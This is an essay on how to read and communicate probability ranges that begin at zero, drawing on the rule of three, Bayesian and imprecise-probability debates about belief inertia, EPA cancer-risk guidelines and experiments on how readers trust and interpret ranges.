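Suppose someone in another room tosses a fair coin, loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver if it lands heads and none if it lands tails, and spins the cylinder. The chance that the gun fires at the first pull of the trigger is then either zero or 1 in 6, about 17 per cent. An onlooker who doesn't know how the coin landed should put the chance at half of 1 in 6, or about 8 per cent, and would be foolish to stand in front of the gun. This is so even though the critic is right that there may be no risk and that nobody has shown that the gun is loaded.

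The argument goes wrong because "risk" changes meaning halfway through. In "there may be no risk", it refers to a fact about the gun, which the coin has already settled. In the conclusion, it refers to the probability a person should act on, which has to allow for both ways the coin could have landed.

The revolver example applies if an interval is read as a range of possible frequencies. Under some other readings, even the critic's first step fails, because the assessor never meant zero as a possible value.

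### Zeros from scales, rounding and single experts

If "0 to 5 per cent" is a class on an official scale, the zero only marks the lower edge of the class. An analyst who uses "remote chance", the UK's term for that class, has not conceded that there may be no risk.

Rounding can also produce a zero. An assessor who rounds a range of 0.4 to 5.2 per cent to whole percentages will print "0 to 5". But 0.4 per cent is 1 in 250, and a risk of that size every year comes to about 33 per cent over a century.

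Rounding to significant figures never turns a small risk into zero, as rounding to a fixed number of decimal places can. In its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (1986), the US Environmental Protection Agency told its staff to round estimates of cancer risk to one significant figure, on the grounds that the estimates were not good enough to justify more. A lifetime risk of 0.00021 then becomes 0.0002.

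When an interval shows the range of experts' estimates, the zero may come from a single expert. Suppose nineteen experts put the chance of a disaster at 5 per cent and one puts it at 0. The range is 0 to 5 per cent, but the average is 4.75. Concluding from the range that there may be no risk means favouring one expert's estimate over those of the other nineteen, and that expert may have rounded a small probability down to 0.

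### A thousand runs without a failure

When an interval comes from trials, the lower end is zero simply because nothing has gone wrong yet. The upper end comes from the same method that gave 5 per cent for 59 clean trials. For *n* independent runs, it is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of a clean record drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.3 per cent.

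Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for series of more than 30 cases. At 30 cases it gives 10 per cent, close to the exact 9.5, but at 10 cases it gives 30 per cent instead of 26. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole operations, and they reminded them that a complication can still happen even if it is absent from a given series.

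The lower end of the interval is zero after ten runs without a failure and still zero after ten million, so readers cannot infer from it how much testing was done. Even a system that fails once in every 1,000 runs on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. Only a failure rules out zero, and one is enough, so anyone who wants trials to exclude zero before accepting that there is a risk is asking to wait for the first failure. That may be tolerable when failures are minor, but it defeats the purpose of assessing catastrophic risk.

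*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example. An established dye for X-ray images causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors have given a new dye to 167 patients, and none has reacted. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent for the new dye's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one. The old dye would have had a 78 per cent chance of producing no reactions in 167 patients, so this result is very weak evidence that the new dye is safer.

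A doctor choosing between the dyes needs a single number. The observed frequency of zero is clearly too low, and the upper limit is probably too high. Laplace's rule starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then updates on the observed results. After *n* trials without a failure, it puts the chance of failure on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2). After 1,000 such trials, that is about 0.1 per cent, a third of the upper limit.

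This answer depends heavily on what one assumes before seeing the data. As Winkler and colleagues point out, Laplace's assumption gives half the weight to failure rates above 50 per cent, which is absurd for a dye that anyone would consider injecting. They prefer to start from the old dye's record, with an average risk of 0.15 per cent for the new dye and a 95 per cent chance that its risk is below 0.75 per cent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average falls to 0.022 per cent. Laplace's rule gives 0.59 per cent, about 27 times as much. An assessor can get an answer as close to zero as they like, but only by assuming beforehand that the reaction almost certainly happens either never or always.

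The question mattered personally to one author, Smith, whose newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the programme's false-positive rate really was zero, the girl certainly had the disorder. But the disorder affected only about 1 baby in 250,000, so even a very low false-positive rate would make a false alarm more likely than a true positive. The chance that she had the disorder was less than 2 per cent if the false-positive rate was at the rule-of-three limit of 3 in 13,000, and about 5 per cent if it was 1 in 14,000, as the paper estimated.

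Neither end of the interval was safe to use. Using zero would have meant telling the parents that their daughter was certainly ill, and the supposedly cautious upper limit made the danger to her look just over a third of the best estimate.

### The confusion with significance tests

The critic's argument closely resembles a common misreading of significance tests, which is probably part of its appeal. Suppose that, in a study, 8 of 1,000 people who drink clean water develop a disease, compared with 12 of 1,000 who drink water containing a solvent. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.5 to 1.3. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant, and a careless press release might say that the solvent has no effect. But the interval also includes an increase of 1.2 points, or two and a half times the normal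 rate of disease. In a study of this size, a true doubling of the rate would fail to reach statistical significance about 60 per cent of the time.

So the inference is already wrong for differences, and it makes even less sense for probabilities. A solvent could in principle protect people, so whether the interval includes zero at least shows whether the data are enough to tell harm from protection. A probability can't be negative, so there is no direction to determine.

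In its 1986 cancer guidelines, EPA warned that studies of human populations can detect only fairly large increases in risk, so negative results "cannot prove the absence of carcinogenic action". A good negative study can still set an upper limit on the risk. EPA also wanted assessments to include, where possible, a study's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

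The guidelines also distinguished "no evidence of risk" from "evidence of no risk". A chemical with inadequate data went into Group D, "not classifiable". To reach Group E, "evidence of non-carcinogenicity", it had to show no sign of causing cancer in at least two adequate animal tests on different species, or in adequate studies of both animals and people. Even then, EPA warned that the chemical might cause cancer under other circumstances. When a critic says that nobody has shown a risk, a listener may assume that the hazard belongs in Group E, although the evidence may justify only Group D.

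### Different averages from the same interval

If the interval summarises a distribution and the assessor is sure the frequency is at most 10 per cent, the probability to act on is the distribution's average. That average depends on how the assessor spreads probability below the 10 per cent limit.

| How the assessor spreads the weight | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 10% | 5% | 5% |
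| Most heavily near 0, falling in a straight line to nothing at 10% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Half on exactly 0, the other half evenly from 0 to 10% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Evenly on a logarithmic scale, from one in a million to 10% | 0.87% | 0.03% |

The third row is the critic's best case. This assessor thinks there is an even chance that the hazard doesn't exist and could truthfully report a median of zero, but the chance of disaster is still 2.5 per cent.

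In the last row, the assessor gives the same weight, 20 per cent, to each of five tenfold ranges, the lowest from one in a million to one in 100,000 and the highest from 1 to 10 per cent. The average of such a distribution is the difference between its ends divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio, or roughly 0.1 ÷ 11.5. The assessor is 80 per cent sure that the risk is below 1 per cent, but the average is close to 1 per cent because about nine-tenths of it comes from the highest range.

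The average probability depends very little on how close the range comes to zero. If the assessor lowers the bottom of the range from one in a million to one in a billion, the median falls from 0.03 to 0.001 per cent, but the average falls only from 0.87 to 0.54 per cent. For the average to fall to 0.1 per cent, the bottom would have to be below one in 10⁴⁴. People who disagree about such a risk would do better to argue about the top of the range.

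People disagree about whether the ordinary average is the right summary. In the comments on Bates's essay on AI risk, one reader favoured the geometric mean of the odds as a default for combining forecasts from equally good forecasters, though with exceptions. The geometric mean of *n* values is the *n*th root of their product. For the last row of the table, the geometric mean of the odds would be about the same as the median.

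Zeros are a serious problem for the geometric mean, because a single forecast of 0 makes the result 0 even if 99 other forecasters say 50 per cent. A zero lowers the ordinary average only in proportion to its weight, and that average still seems right for one person's decision about one event.

### Why evidence may never move a zero

If the interval stands for a set of probabilities, the critic has a better case, because "no risk" is one of the values the person holds. That value is a problem because it may stay in the set whatever the person learns.

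Suppose the range of probabilities from 0 to 10 per cent represents an engineer's belief that a dam has a hidden crack. A sensor then gives a reading that is 1,000 times more likely if there is a crack than if there isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the reading multiplies the odds for each probability in the range by 1,000. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9, which become 1,000 to 9, or 99.1 per cent. A probability of 1 per cent becomes 91 per cent, and 0.1 per cent becomes 50 per cent. But a probability of zero has odds of zero, so it stays at zero. The engineer's range is now 0 to 99.1 per cent, and a second reading like the first would make it 0 to 99.999 per cent.

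Reassuring evidence can still lower the upper end of the interval. A reading that is 1,000 times more likely without a crack brings it down from 10 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. Evidence can therefore bring every probability in the set close to zero, but no evidence short of proof can raise them all above 50 per cent. An engineer who treats "the range includes zero" as a reason to wait will have that reason until the dam fails.

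Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. They usually discuss the most extreme case, in which someone with no evidence has a set of probabilities covering the whole range from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem back at least to Isaac Levi's work in 1980. Peter Walley, a statistician who wrote a standard book on sets of probabilities in 1991, was not troubled by it. He called sets this wide "rather trivial models", suitable for complete ignorance but of little practical use, and noted that slightly narrower sets can lead to reasonable conclusions.

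Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Most people would conclude that the coin is roughly fair, but a person who starts with the full range of probabilities still has the full range afterwards. The philosopher James Joyce accepts this result, saying that "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some prior view of how the data should change one's mind.

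Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, gives an example that makes this hard to accept. Either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly a tenth of them are, and you have no idea which. Someone draws a marble and puts it back four billion times, and every marble drawn is green. You should surely think it more likely than not that all the marbles are green, but if your interval started as the full range from 0 to 1, it hasn't changed. Joyce's defence doesn't seem to apply here, because you do know how the data bear on the question, since drawing a green marble is ten times as likely if all of them are green. The same is true of the engineer and the sensor.

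### Attempts to get the set moving again

An obvious remedy, which changes almost nothing, is a rule that philosophers call regularity, under which only impossible events get a probability of zero. The engineer's range would then include every probability above zero, up to 10 per cent. Any tiny probability after the reading comes from updating an even tinier one, which was also in the range, so the new range is everything above zero up to 99.1 per cent. Rinard and Vallinder both make this point about the full range.

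A definite lower bound above zero does work in the dam example. If the engineer's lowest initial probability is one in a million, the range is 0.1 to 99.1 per cent after one reading, 50 to 99.999 per cent after two, and entirely above 99.9 per cent after three.

Another of Rinard's examples suggests a way to set a lower bound above zero. One urn holds 999,999 green marbles and one white one. You know nothing about the colours in a second urn. You should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn, so every probability in your set for drawing green from the second should be below 999,999 in a million. Similarly, if an assessor is sure that a disaster is more likely than drawing the white marble from the first urn, their lowest probability for the disaster must be above one in a million.

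Floors don't help when the members of a set disagree about how much to learn from evidence. Joyce suggested, without endorsing it, excluding starting probabilities near 0 and 1, along with any member that rules out some range of biases altogether. Vallinder proved that this fails for the coin, because for any record of tosses and any value inside the starting range, some permitted member will still give that value afterwards.

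Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, attributes the problem to stubborn members rather than extreme ones. Bradley describes each member by a starting probability and a stubbornness, which acts as a count of imaginary earlier trials. Suppose two members both start with a 0.1 per cent chance that a valve will fail, one with a stubbornness of 2 and the other with a stubbornness of a million. The valve then fails in 100 of 1,000 trials. The first member rises to 10 per cent, but the second rises only to 0.11 per cent. If stubbornness has no limit, some members will always be so stubborn that the record barely changes them.

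The solution is to cap it. With a cap of 2, the set can start with everything between 0 and 100 per cent and still narrow as evidence comes in. After 1,000 trials with 100 failures, it runs from just under 10 per cent to 10.2 per cent. After 1,000 trials without a failure, it runs from 0 to 0.2 per cent, and the lower end rises above zero as soon as the valve fails once. This works well for valves but is much less helpful for a disaster that can happen only once, where the evidence has to come from something like the engineer's sensor.

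Vallinder raises a deeper objection. Many philosophers adopt sets of probabilities because they think a single number goes beyond the evidence, but a floor or a cap goes beyond it too. Vallinder argues that without such limits, inertia affects nearly everything, because a person would have to hold the full range for any claim that the evidence neither proves nor disproves. Bradley replies that the cap can reflect how much risk of error a person is willing to take in drawing conclusions. For someone writing a public risk assessment, allowing this much judgement seems a minor concession, since the alternative is a range that no warning can change.

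A different proposal discards any member that gave too low a probability to something that then happened. Suppose the sensor's reading was certain if the dam had a crack, and had a 1 in 1,000 chance otherwise. If the engineer discards every member that gave the reading less than a 1 per cent chance, she removes all those that started below about 0.9 per cent, and the new range is 90 to 99.1 per cent. But the result depends on how the evidence arrives. If it came as three separate readings, each certain if the dam had a crack and each with a 1 in 10 chance otherwise, every member would survive and the range would again start at zero. Vallinder objects that, under this rule, the order of the evidence can matter and the set can end up empty.

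Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that inertia can make people's beliefs depend on whether they thought of a possibility before or after getting the evidence. *Evidentialism, inertia, and imprecise probability* defends Henry Kyburg's older system, which updates differently and avoids inertia in a wide range of cases. Lyon (2017) adds a best guess to the set, which an assessor could presumably revise and report even if the range around it did not change.

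### When zero belongs in the range

Assessors sometimes have good reason to include zero in an interval, because the hazard may not exist. EPA's 1986 guidelines dealt with this situation. The agency's assessors often had results only from animals given high doses of a chemical, and had to estimate the risk to people exposed to far lower doses. Suppose a chemical causes tumours in 20 per cent of rats, and people get one ten-thousandth of the rats' dose. If risk is proportional to dose, the risk to people is 1 in 50,000. But if the body can repair all the damage below a certain dose, the risk to people may be exactly zero. Both theories can fit the results from the rats.

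EPA's standard method assumed that risk was proportional to dose at low levels. In its guidelines, EPA called the result a "plausible upper limit" and said the true risk was unknown and "may be as low as zero". It told assessors to state both ends of this range, and acknowledged that there was no established way to produce a best estimate between them.

The agency did not conclude that there was no risk. It thought it reasonable, for practical purposes, to treat a chemical as if it endangered people when there was sufficient evidence that it caused cancer in animals. It also required every figure to carry a rating of the evidence, as in "2 × 10⁻⁴ [B2]", where B2 meant a probable human carcinogen, usually based on animal tests. Readers could then see how large the risk might be and how good the evidence was that the chemical caused cancer at all.

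Giving a range with no best estimate lets the critic pick the bottom and others pick the top. Travis (1987), a review of 132 US regulatory decisions, lists saccharin, an artificial sweetener, as causing 1,200 cancer deaths a year. The US Food and Drug Administration had said that this was an upper limit and that the real number was between zero and 1,200. The review includes this caveat but uses the published maximum figures as given.

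EPA replaced its guidelines in 2005. In a later explanation of its cancer estimates, EPA wrote that the actual risk "is likely to be lower, but may be greater". It added that its upper bounds are not true confidence limits, because they depend on assumptions about low doses that nobody can quantify. This wording is better because readers can see which way the estimate probably errs and that the top of the range is not a guarantee, though they still don't get a number to use.

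A range of possible frequencies can include zero, even though nothing is certain and an assessor's own probability should presumably be above zero for any disaster that isn't strictly impossible. If physics forbids the form of matter that people feared a particle collider would create, the frequency of that disaster is exactly zero, but nobody can be completely sure that it does. Starting the range at 0.001 per cent would imply, without evidence, that the hazard is real.

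A clearer statement would separate the two questions: "There is about a 60 per cent chance that this hazard doesn't exist. If it does, the risk is between 1 and 5 per cent." If the average within that range is 3 per cent, the overall probability is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 per cent. This statement still allows for zero risk, but gives that possibility a probability that others can dispute. A critic who thinks the hazard is imaginary can argue for 90 per cent instead of 60, which would lower the overall probability to 0.3 per cent. The 60 per cent will often be a guess, and an assessor who is unwilling to guess can at least explain why the hazard might not exist.

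### "0 to 5", "up to 5" and "above zero, at most 5"

Writers who want a short phrase have three obvious options, which differ only in how they treat zero. All three fit a true risk of one in a billion or 3 per cent but exclude 6 per cent.

"0 to 5 per cent" is the most ambiguous of the three wordings, however lay readers interpret it, because the writer doesn't explain why the range starts at zero. The risk might really be zero, or the writer might have rounded down from 0.4 per cent, used a preset category that starts at zero, or seen no failures in testing.

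A writer who says "up to 5 per cent" commits only to an upper limit. This is close to an interpretation of intervals that Rinard proposes, in which a person who gives a range rules out the values outside it but makes no claim about the values inside. The phrase also suits a test record with no failures, where the evidence supports only an upper limit. Aronson uses it this way in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, writing that if nobody in a study of 1,000 people has a particular reaction, there is "up to" a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing it later. But "up to" sounds like a firm limit, and this figure is a 95 per cent confidence limit that the true rate may exceed.

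"Above zero, at most 5 per cent" is the only one of the three that rules out the critic's conclusion. It therefore needs support that the other two don't, such as a known way for the disaster to happen or a past near miss. A thousand clean runs can't provide it. But the writer has said very little about the size of the risk, since one in a billion is above zero. A writer with grounds for a higher floor should state it, as in "0.1 to 5 per cent".

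When the evidence is a test record, it is most informative to report the record itself: "The system completed 1,000 runs without a failure. If it failed more than 0.3 per cent of the time, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty." This wording shows readers where the upper limit comes from and leaves out the zero that they could mistake for no risk.

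## How readers respond to wide and narrow intervals

Even when an assessor means something exact by a range, readers may interpret it differently. Psychologists have run many experiments on this, but most used ranges for a quantity, such as 439 to 698 deaths a day, which anyone can check once the deaths have been counted. Statements about catastrophe usually give a range for a probability, such as a 1 to 5 per cent chance. Whether or not the disaster happens, the outcome doesn't show whether its probability was in that range.

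### Ranges for a cancer risk

In 1992 the EPA told its staff that thorough accounts of uncertainty would increase public confidence in its science. Hardly anyone had tested this claim, so the agency paid for experiments, which Johnson and Slovic (1994) describe in *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*. They wrote mock newspaper stories about "butydin", an invented chemical from an abandoned waste site, and recruited readers through a University of Oregon newspaper.

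In August 1993, 180 people each read one story that put the added risk of cancer from contaminated drinking water at either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Some versions gave only that figure, while others added that the true risk could be anywhere from zero to ten times the estimate. Many readers missed whether their story gave a range, even though they could look back at it while answering. Among readers who noticed a risk figure, a fifth of those given a range reported a single number, and nearly half of those given a single number reported a range. The main comparison therefore covers only the 92 people who had read their story correctly, 36 with a single number and 56 with a range.

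| | Single number | Range starting at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the risk as high | 14% | 34% |
| Were somewhat or very worried | 58% | 73% |
| Called the risk information uncertain | 28% | 54% |

The range seems to have made people more worried, even though it started at zero. The evidence is thin, because the first row compares 5 people with 19 and the table leaves out half the sample. The range also gave readers a good reason for concern, since its top was ten times the single estimate. Someone who read "zero to 1 in 100" and thought every value equally likely would get an average of 1 in 200, five times the 1 in 1,000 that other readers saw.

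Johnson and Slovic ran another study with 217 people and a story set in the readers' own city, Eugene. This time the story also gave the expected number of cancer cases, and the range version explained that uncertainty is normal in science. The range made no significant difference to most answers, but among the 135 people who had read the story correctly, those given a range again rated the risk as higher.

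A German experiment suggests that the higher upper estimate alarmed the Oregon readers more than the uncertainty did. In *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* (2021), Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein gave students a text about childhood leukaemia and the electromagnetic fields around power lines. Some read only the upper estimate, 2,400 cases worldwide, and others read a range of 100 to 2,400. The researchers expected the added lower figure to calm people, but it had no effect on how large the students thought the risk was or how frightening they found the text. The comparison with Oregon is loose because this range described a number of cases rather than a probability.

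### Where readers put the true value

In later surveys, Johnson and Slovic found that people lean towards the top of a range given for a risk. About half of the Oregon respondents said they would believe the highest number was correct (Johnson and Slovic, 2003, *Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates*). When the researchers asked people to estimate the community's risk themselves, 14 per cent put it at or above the top of the government's range.

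In the three studies reported in *At Home on the Range*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found readers more evenly divided over how to interpret a range. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants saw a range and chose between three descriptions of it: all values equally likely, middle values more likely, or extreme values more likely. Similar numbers chose the first two, and few chose the third. Results were similar for ranges of quantities and ranges of probabilities, which few researchers have compared directly.

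Neither popular answer suits a typical range for a rare disaster, in which most of the probability lies near the bottom. For the engineer's "0 to 5 per cent", both give an estimate of 2.5 per cent, but the engineer's own average was 0.95 per cent. Adding a best estimate or a simple graph should help, since Dieckmann and colleagues found that both changed how people perceived the distribution.

In one study, more numerate participants were more inclined to think the middle values of an interval were the most likely. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports the opposite, with highly numerate people more inclined to see the values as roughly equally likely, even though their estimates were more accurate overall. Being good with numbers evidently doesn't help a reader know which distribution the writer had in mind.

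When the shape of the distribution within a range is unclear, people can choose the one that suits them. *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017) reports two further studies by Dieckmann's team, in which people's motivations and worldviews affected where in a range they thought the truth lay. The effect remained after the team allowed for numeracy and reasoning ability, but it shrank when a graph made the correct reading clear. On this evidence, a bare "0 to 5 per cent" for an AI catastrophe is likely to leave a sceptic thinking of 0 and a worried reader thinking of 5, with both believing they have accepted the assessor's figures.

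### Whether a wide range sounds more certain

A wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the true value, but it gives the reader less information. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature in Oslo will be between −35 and 35 °C is almost certain to be right, but it is too wide to help anyone decide what clothes to pack.

In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019) tested which of these properties people notice. In five experiments, 923 students and online workers from Norway, the UK and the US compared forecasts by two imaginary teams of climate scientists. One team might predict warming of 1.1 to 6.4 °C and the other 2.2 to 5.4 °C. The first range contains the second, so it is at least as likely to be right.

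Most participants said the wide range conveyed more uncertainty. They were much more divided when the researchers asked which forecast was more likely, or more certain, to be correct. Only about 40 per cent chose the wide range, and about 25 per cent mistakenly chose the narrow one. These pooled results don't support the statement in a later review by Teigen, a co-author, that a majority had judged the wide ranges more certain to be correct.

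In a sixth experiment, the researchers explained both ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo, using predictions of sea-level rise. The students found it more natural and logical to associate wide ranges with uncertainty than with accuracy, though the average difference was less than half a point on a seven-point scale. In another experiment, participants thought the team with the narrow range had more expertise. An honest assessor who widens a range because the evidence is poor may therefore look less competent than one who doesn't.

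Stating how likely the interval is to contain the true value seems to correct much of this misreading. Løhre and colleagues cite a study in which most people called a wide range with 90 per cent probability more certain than a narrow one with 50 per cent. Writers may need the reminder too. According to Teigen, software developers estimating how long a job would take gave equally wide ranges whether they were supposed to be 90, 75 or 50 per cent sure.

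People also treat the ends of a range as strict cutoffs. Teigen describes experiments in which participants learned the outcome and then judged the forecast. They counted any outcome inside the range as correctly predicted, including one exactly at the end, and judged the forecast much more harshly when the outcome fell just outside, whatever the range's stated probability. A forecaster who gives 50 per cent ranges should miss half the time, but readers will apparently treat each miss as a failure.

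All of these ranges described quantities, and the results don't apply directly to probabilities. A forecaster can widen a temperature range in both directions and keep the same middle value. A probability range that starts at zero can only widen upwards, so "0 to 10 per cent" is both less precise and more alarming than "0 to 1 per cent". If readers react differently to the two, their reactions alone don't show whether they noticed the width or only the higher upper limit.

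### "Up to" and other one-sided statements

There is much less research on statements that give only one end of a range. Teigen notes that people use them all the time but that psychologists have rarely studied what they convey. Researchers don't even know whether readers find them more or less trustworthy than complete ranges.

Researchers know that one-sided statements, like probability words, steer readers toward a particular interpretation. "More than 100 people" suggests a crowd and "less than 200" suggests a disappointing turnout, although both are true of 150. Similarly, "at most 5 per cent" and "up to 5 per cent" could leave different impressions even though they set the same limit. A shop advertises "up to 50 per cent off" rather than "at most 50 per cent off" because it wants customers to focus on the 50. We can only guess whether the two phrases also leave different impressions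 when they describe the probability of a disaster.

The German leukaemia experiment comes fairly close to testing the effect of interval width. One group saw only the upper estimate and another saw both ends, and the two groups responded alike. In a study of sea-level rise by Howe and colleagues, however, people trusted a worst case on its own less than a complete range. Wiedemann and colleagues add that the complete range lost this advantage when participants also read that scientists could not fully quantify the uncertainty. Assessors of catastrophic risk nearly always have to admit this, so giving a complete range may not earn them more trust.

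### What a range does to trust

Johnson and Slovic asked their readers whether discussing a range made the agency seem more honest. Of the 56 people in the August experiment who had noticed the range, 66 per cent agreed that it did, and 34 per cent said that it made the agency seem less competent. A member of one of their discussion groups called EPA "the honest imbeciles".

Later results were less favourable to ranges. Johnson and Slovic (1998), in *Lay views on uncertainty in environmental health risk assessment*, surveyed 280 residents of Eugene, most of them students. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in the follow-up to the first experiments, as many people disagreed as agreed that a range was a sign of honesty, and about 40 per cent didn't think the government was telling the truth. In New Jersey, Johnson put a similar scenario to 213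 people who lived within a mile of a factory, but with industry experts as the source. Asked why the experts had given a range, 44 per cent said the experts didn't know the risk, and 32 per cent suspected deception, usually to make the risk look smaller.

These answers show what people think of a range when someone draws their attention to it, but they may react differently when they just read one. A safer test is to give different people different versions and compare their trust afterwards. When Johnson and Slovic did this in their 217-person experiment, the range had no significant effect on ratings of the EPA's honesty or competence. People's general views, such as how serious they thought local environmental problems were, predicted those ratings much better.

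Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) made such comparisons on a larger scale in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Their first four experiments had 4,249 participants and covered UK unemployment, tigers in India, global warming and migration. In one version, participants read that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Another version added a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third replaced the range with a statement that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

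The table combines the four experiments. It shows how far trust fell, in standard deviations, compared with the version that mentioned no uncertainty.

| | Numerical range added | Verbal statement added |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Trust in the source | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.21 |

In an experiment on the *BBC News* website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent. Those who saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure less certain than those who saw no range, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. It would still be reasonable to trust a number a little less after learning that it is uncertain.

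Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17 per cent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. One version added "range between 10% and 34%", and another expressed the uncertainty in words. The figure is a rate, so an older reader could take it as a personal probability. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement significantly lowered trust in the people who produced the number, by just 0.12 points.

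Results for forecasts are more mixed. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, Kerr and colleagues found that adding a range of 371 to 1,081 to a forecast of 591 deaths a day did not reduce trust. But they cite another team's experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than those who saw one number did. The 2025 review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* concludes that the effects on credibility are mostly neutral or positive, with some exceptions, and that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones.

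In the study of electromagnetic fields, numerical ranges appeared safer to use than verbal hedges, though this may not hold generally. Giving a range of leukaemia cases had no effect on any of the students' answers. In a separate experiment, readers had less confidence in the assessors' competence when a text called it only "likely" that mobile-phone radiation causes headaches than when it presented the effect as a fact. In a third experiment, casting doubt on whether exposure limits protect people from unproven long-term harm raised readers' fears but did not reduce their trust in the limits.

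However, those three experiments differed in more than format. The numerical range was about the size of a risk, while the words were about whether a hazard existed and whether the protection worked. The verbal statement about unemployment also gave no indication of how far off the figure might be. So the trouble may come from not giving the size of the uncertainty, and a sentence such as "it could be 5 per cent higher or lower" might do no harm. For many catastrophes the main doubt is whether the hazard exists at all, so the headache experiment is more relevant than the one with the range.

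Readers may also trust a range less when it comes without a best estimate. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, describing a fall in unemployment as "between 17,000 and 215,000" reduced trust in the figure by about a third of a standard deviation. Giving 116,000 first, with the same range in brackets, did not significantly reduce trust. Many statements of catastrophic risk, including "0 to 5 per cent", give a range without a best estimate.

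When a range covers several experts' views, readers may respond to the disagreement. In *Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates*, Johnson and Slovic describe Oregonians who read that most scientists thought a risk was low and a few thought it was higher, though still small. Most of these readers assumed the worst. In the *Conflictive Uncertainty* (2025) experiments, people rated sources that gave conflicting information about a medicine as about half a standard deviation less credible than sources that gave ambiguous information, even when the sources were doctors. An assessor who writes "experts' estimates run from 0 to 5 per cent" may therefore lose more credibility than one who writes "our estimate is 0 to 5 per cent".

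### Very small probabilities

Nearly all the large experiments on trust used familiar statistics and fairly narrow ranges. The original unemployment range extended less than 5 per cent either side of the estimate. Van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled it, and neither change affected how uncertain people thought the number was. Even the doubled range is far narrower than those for catastrophic risk, where the upper end may be a hundred or ten thousand times the lower.

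In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) came closer to how officials learn about catastrophes by giving people mock intelligence forecasts with either a single probability or a range. In one study, participants found the range more useful for making decisions when the probability was high, but the single number more useful when the probability was low. People who receive warnings of rare disasters may therefore be the least likely to want a range.

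Once participants knew the outcome, they tended to see forecasters who had given a range as less blameworthy and more credible. This gives forecasters a motive to make their ranges wider than the evidence requires. Readers who dislike wide ranges before the outcome is known would give them a reason to narrow their ranges.

Readers may hardly notice the width of an interval when the probabilities are very small. In the August 1993 experiment, one risk was a thousand times the other, but the average rating rose only from 3.16 to 4.07 on a seven-point scale. In New Jersey, the industry experts' estimate was one in a million, with a range from one in 10 million to one in 100,000, and 87 per cent of respondents said they would be very concerned about living near the plant. If a thousandfold difference in risk changes the average rating by less than a point, readers probably won't notice a tenfold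 change in one end of a range unless the writer compares it with something familiar.

Smaller numbers can also look less reliable. In August 1993, readers thought a risk estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 was more preliminary than one of 1 in 1,000. In a later Oregon survey, a third of respondents felt no safer after reading that the government had tried to get a more accurate number and revised a risk from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000,000.

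Adding a numerical range reduces trust in the source little, if at all. This finding is the most likely to hold for catastrophes, because it held for different topics and across 12 countries. The evidence that unquantified uncertainty lowers trust in the number is nearly as strong, but the effect on trust in the source is less consistent. The evidence that people take a wide range as an admission of ignorance also looks solid, but it comes from climate forecasts. Little is known about how people respond to a range such as 0.001 to 0.1 per cent.

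### Whether a lower end of zero reassures

In May 1993, Johnson and Slovic tested whether people are calmer about a risk when told that it could be as low as zero. They gave 272 people stories that put a risk at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Some stories added that the true risk could be as low as a tenth of that figure, a thousandth of it, or zero. The wording made no detectable difference to how people rated the risk. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because only 68 people saw each wording and most of those who saw no range believed that they had seen one.

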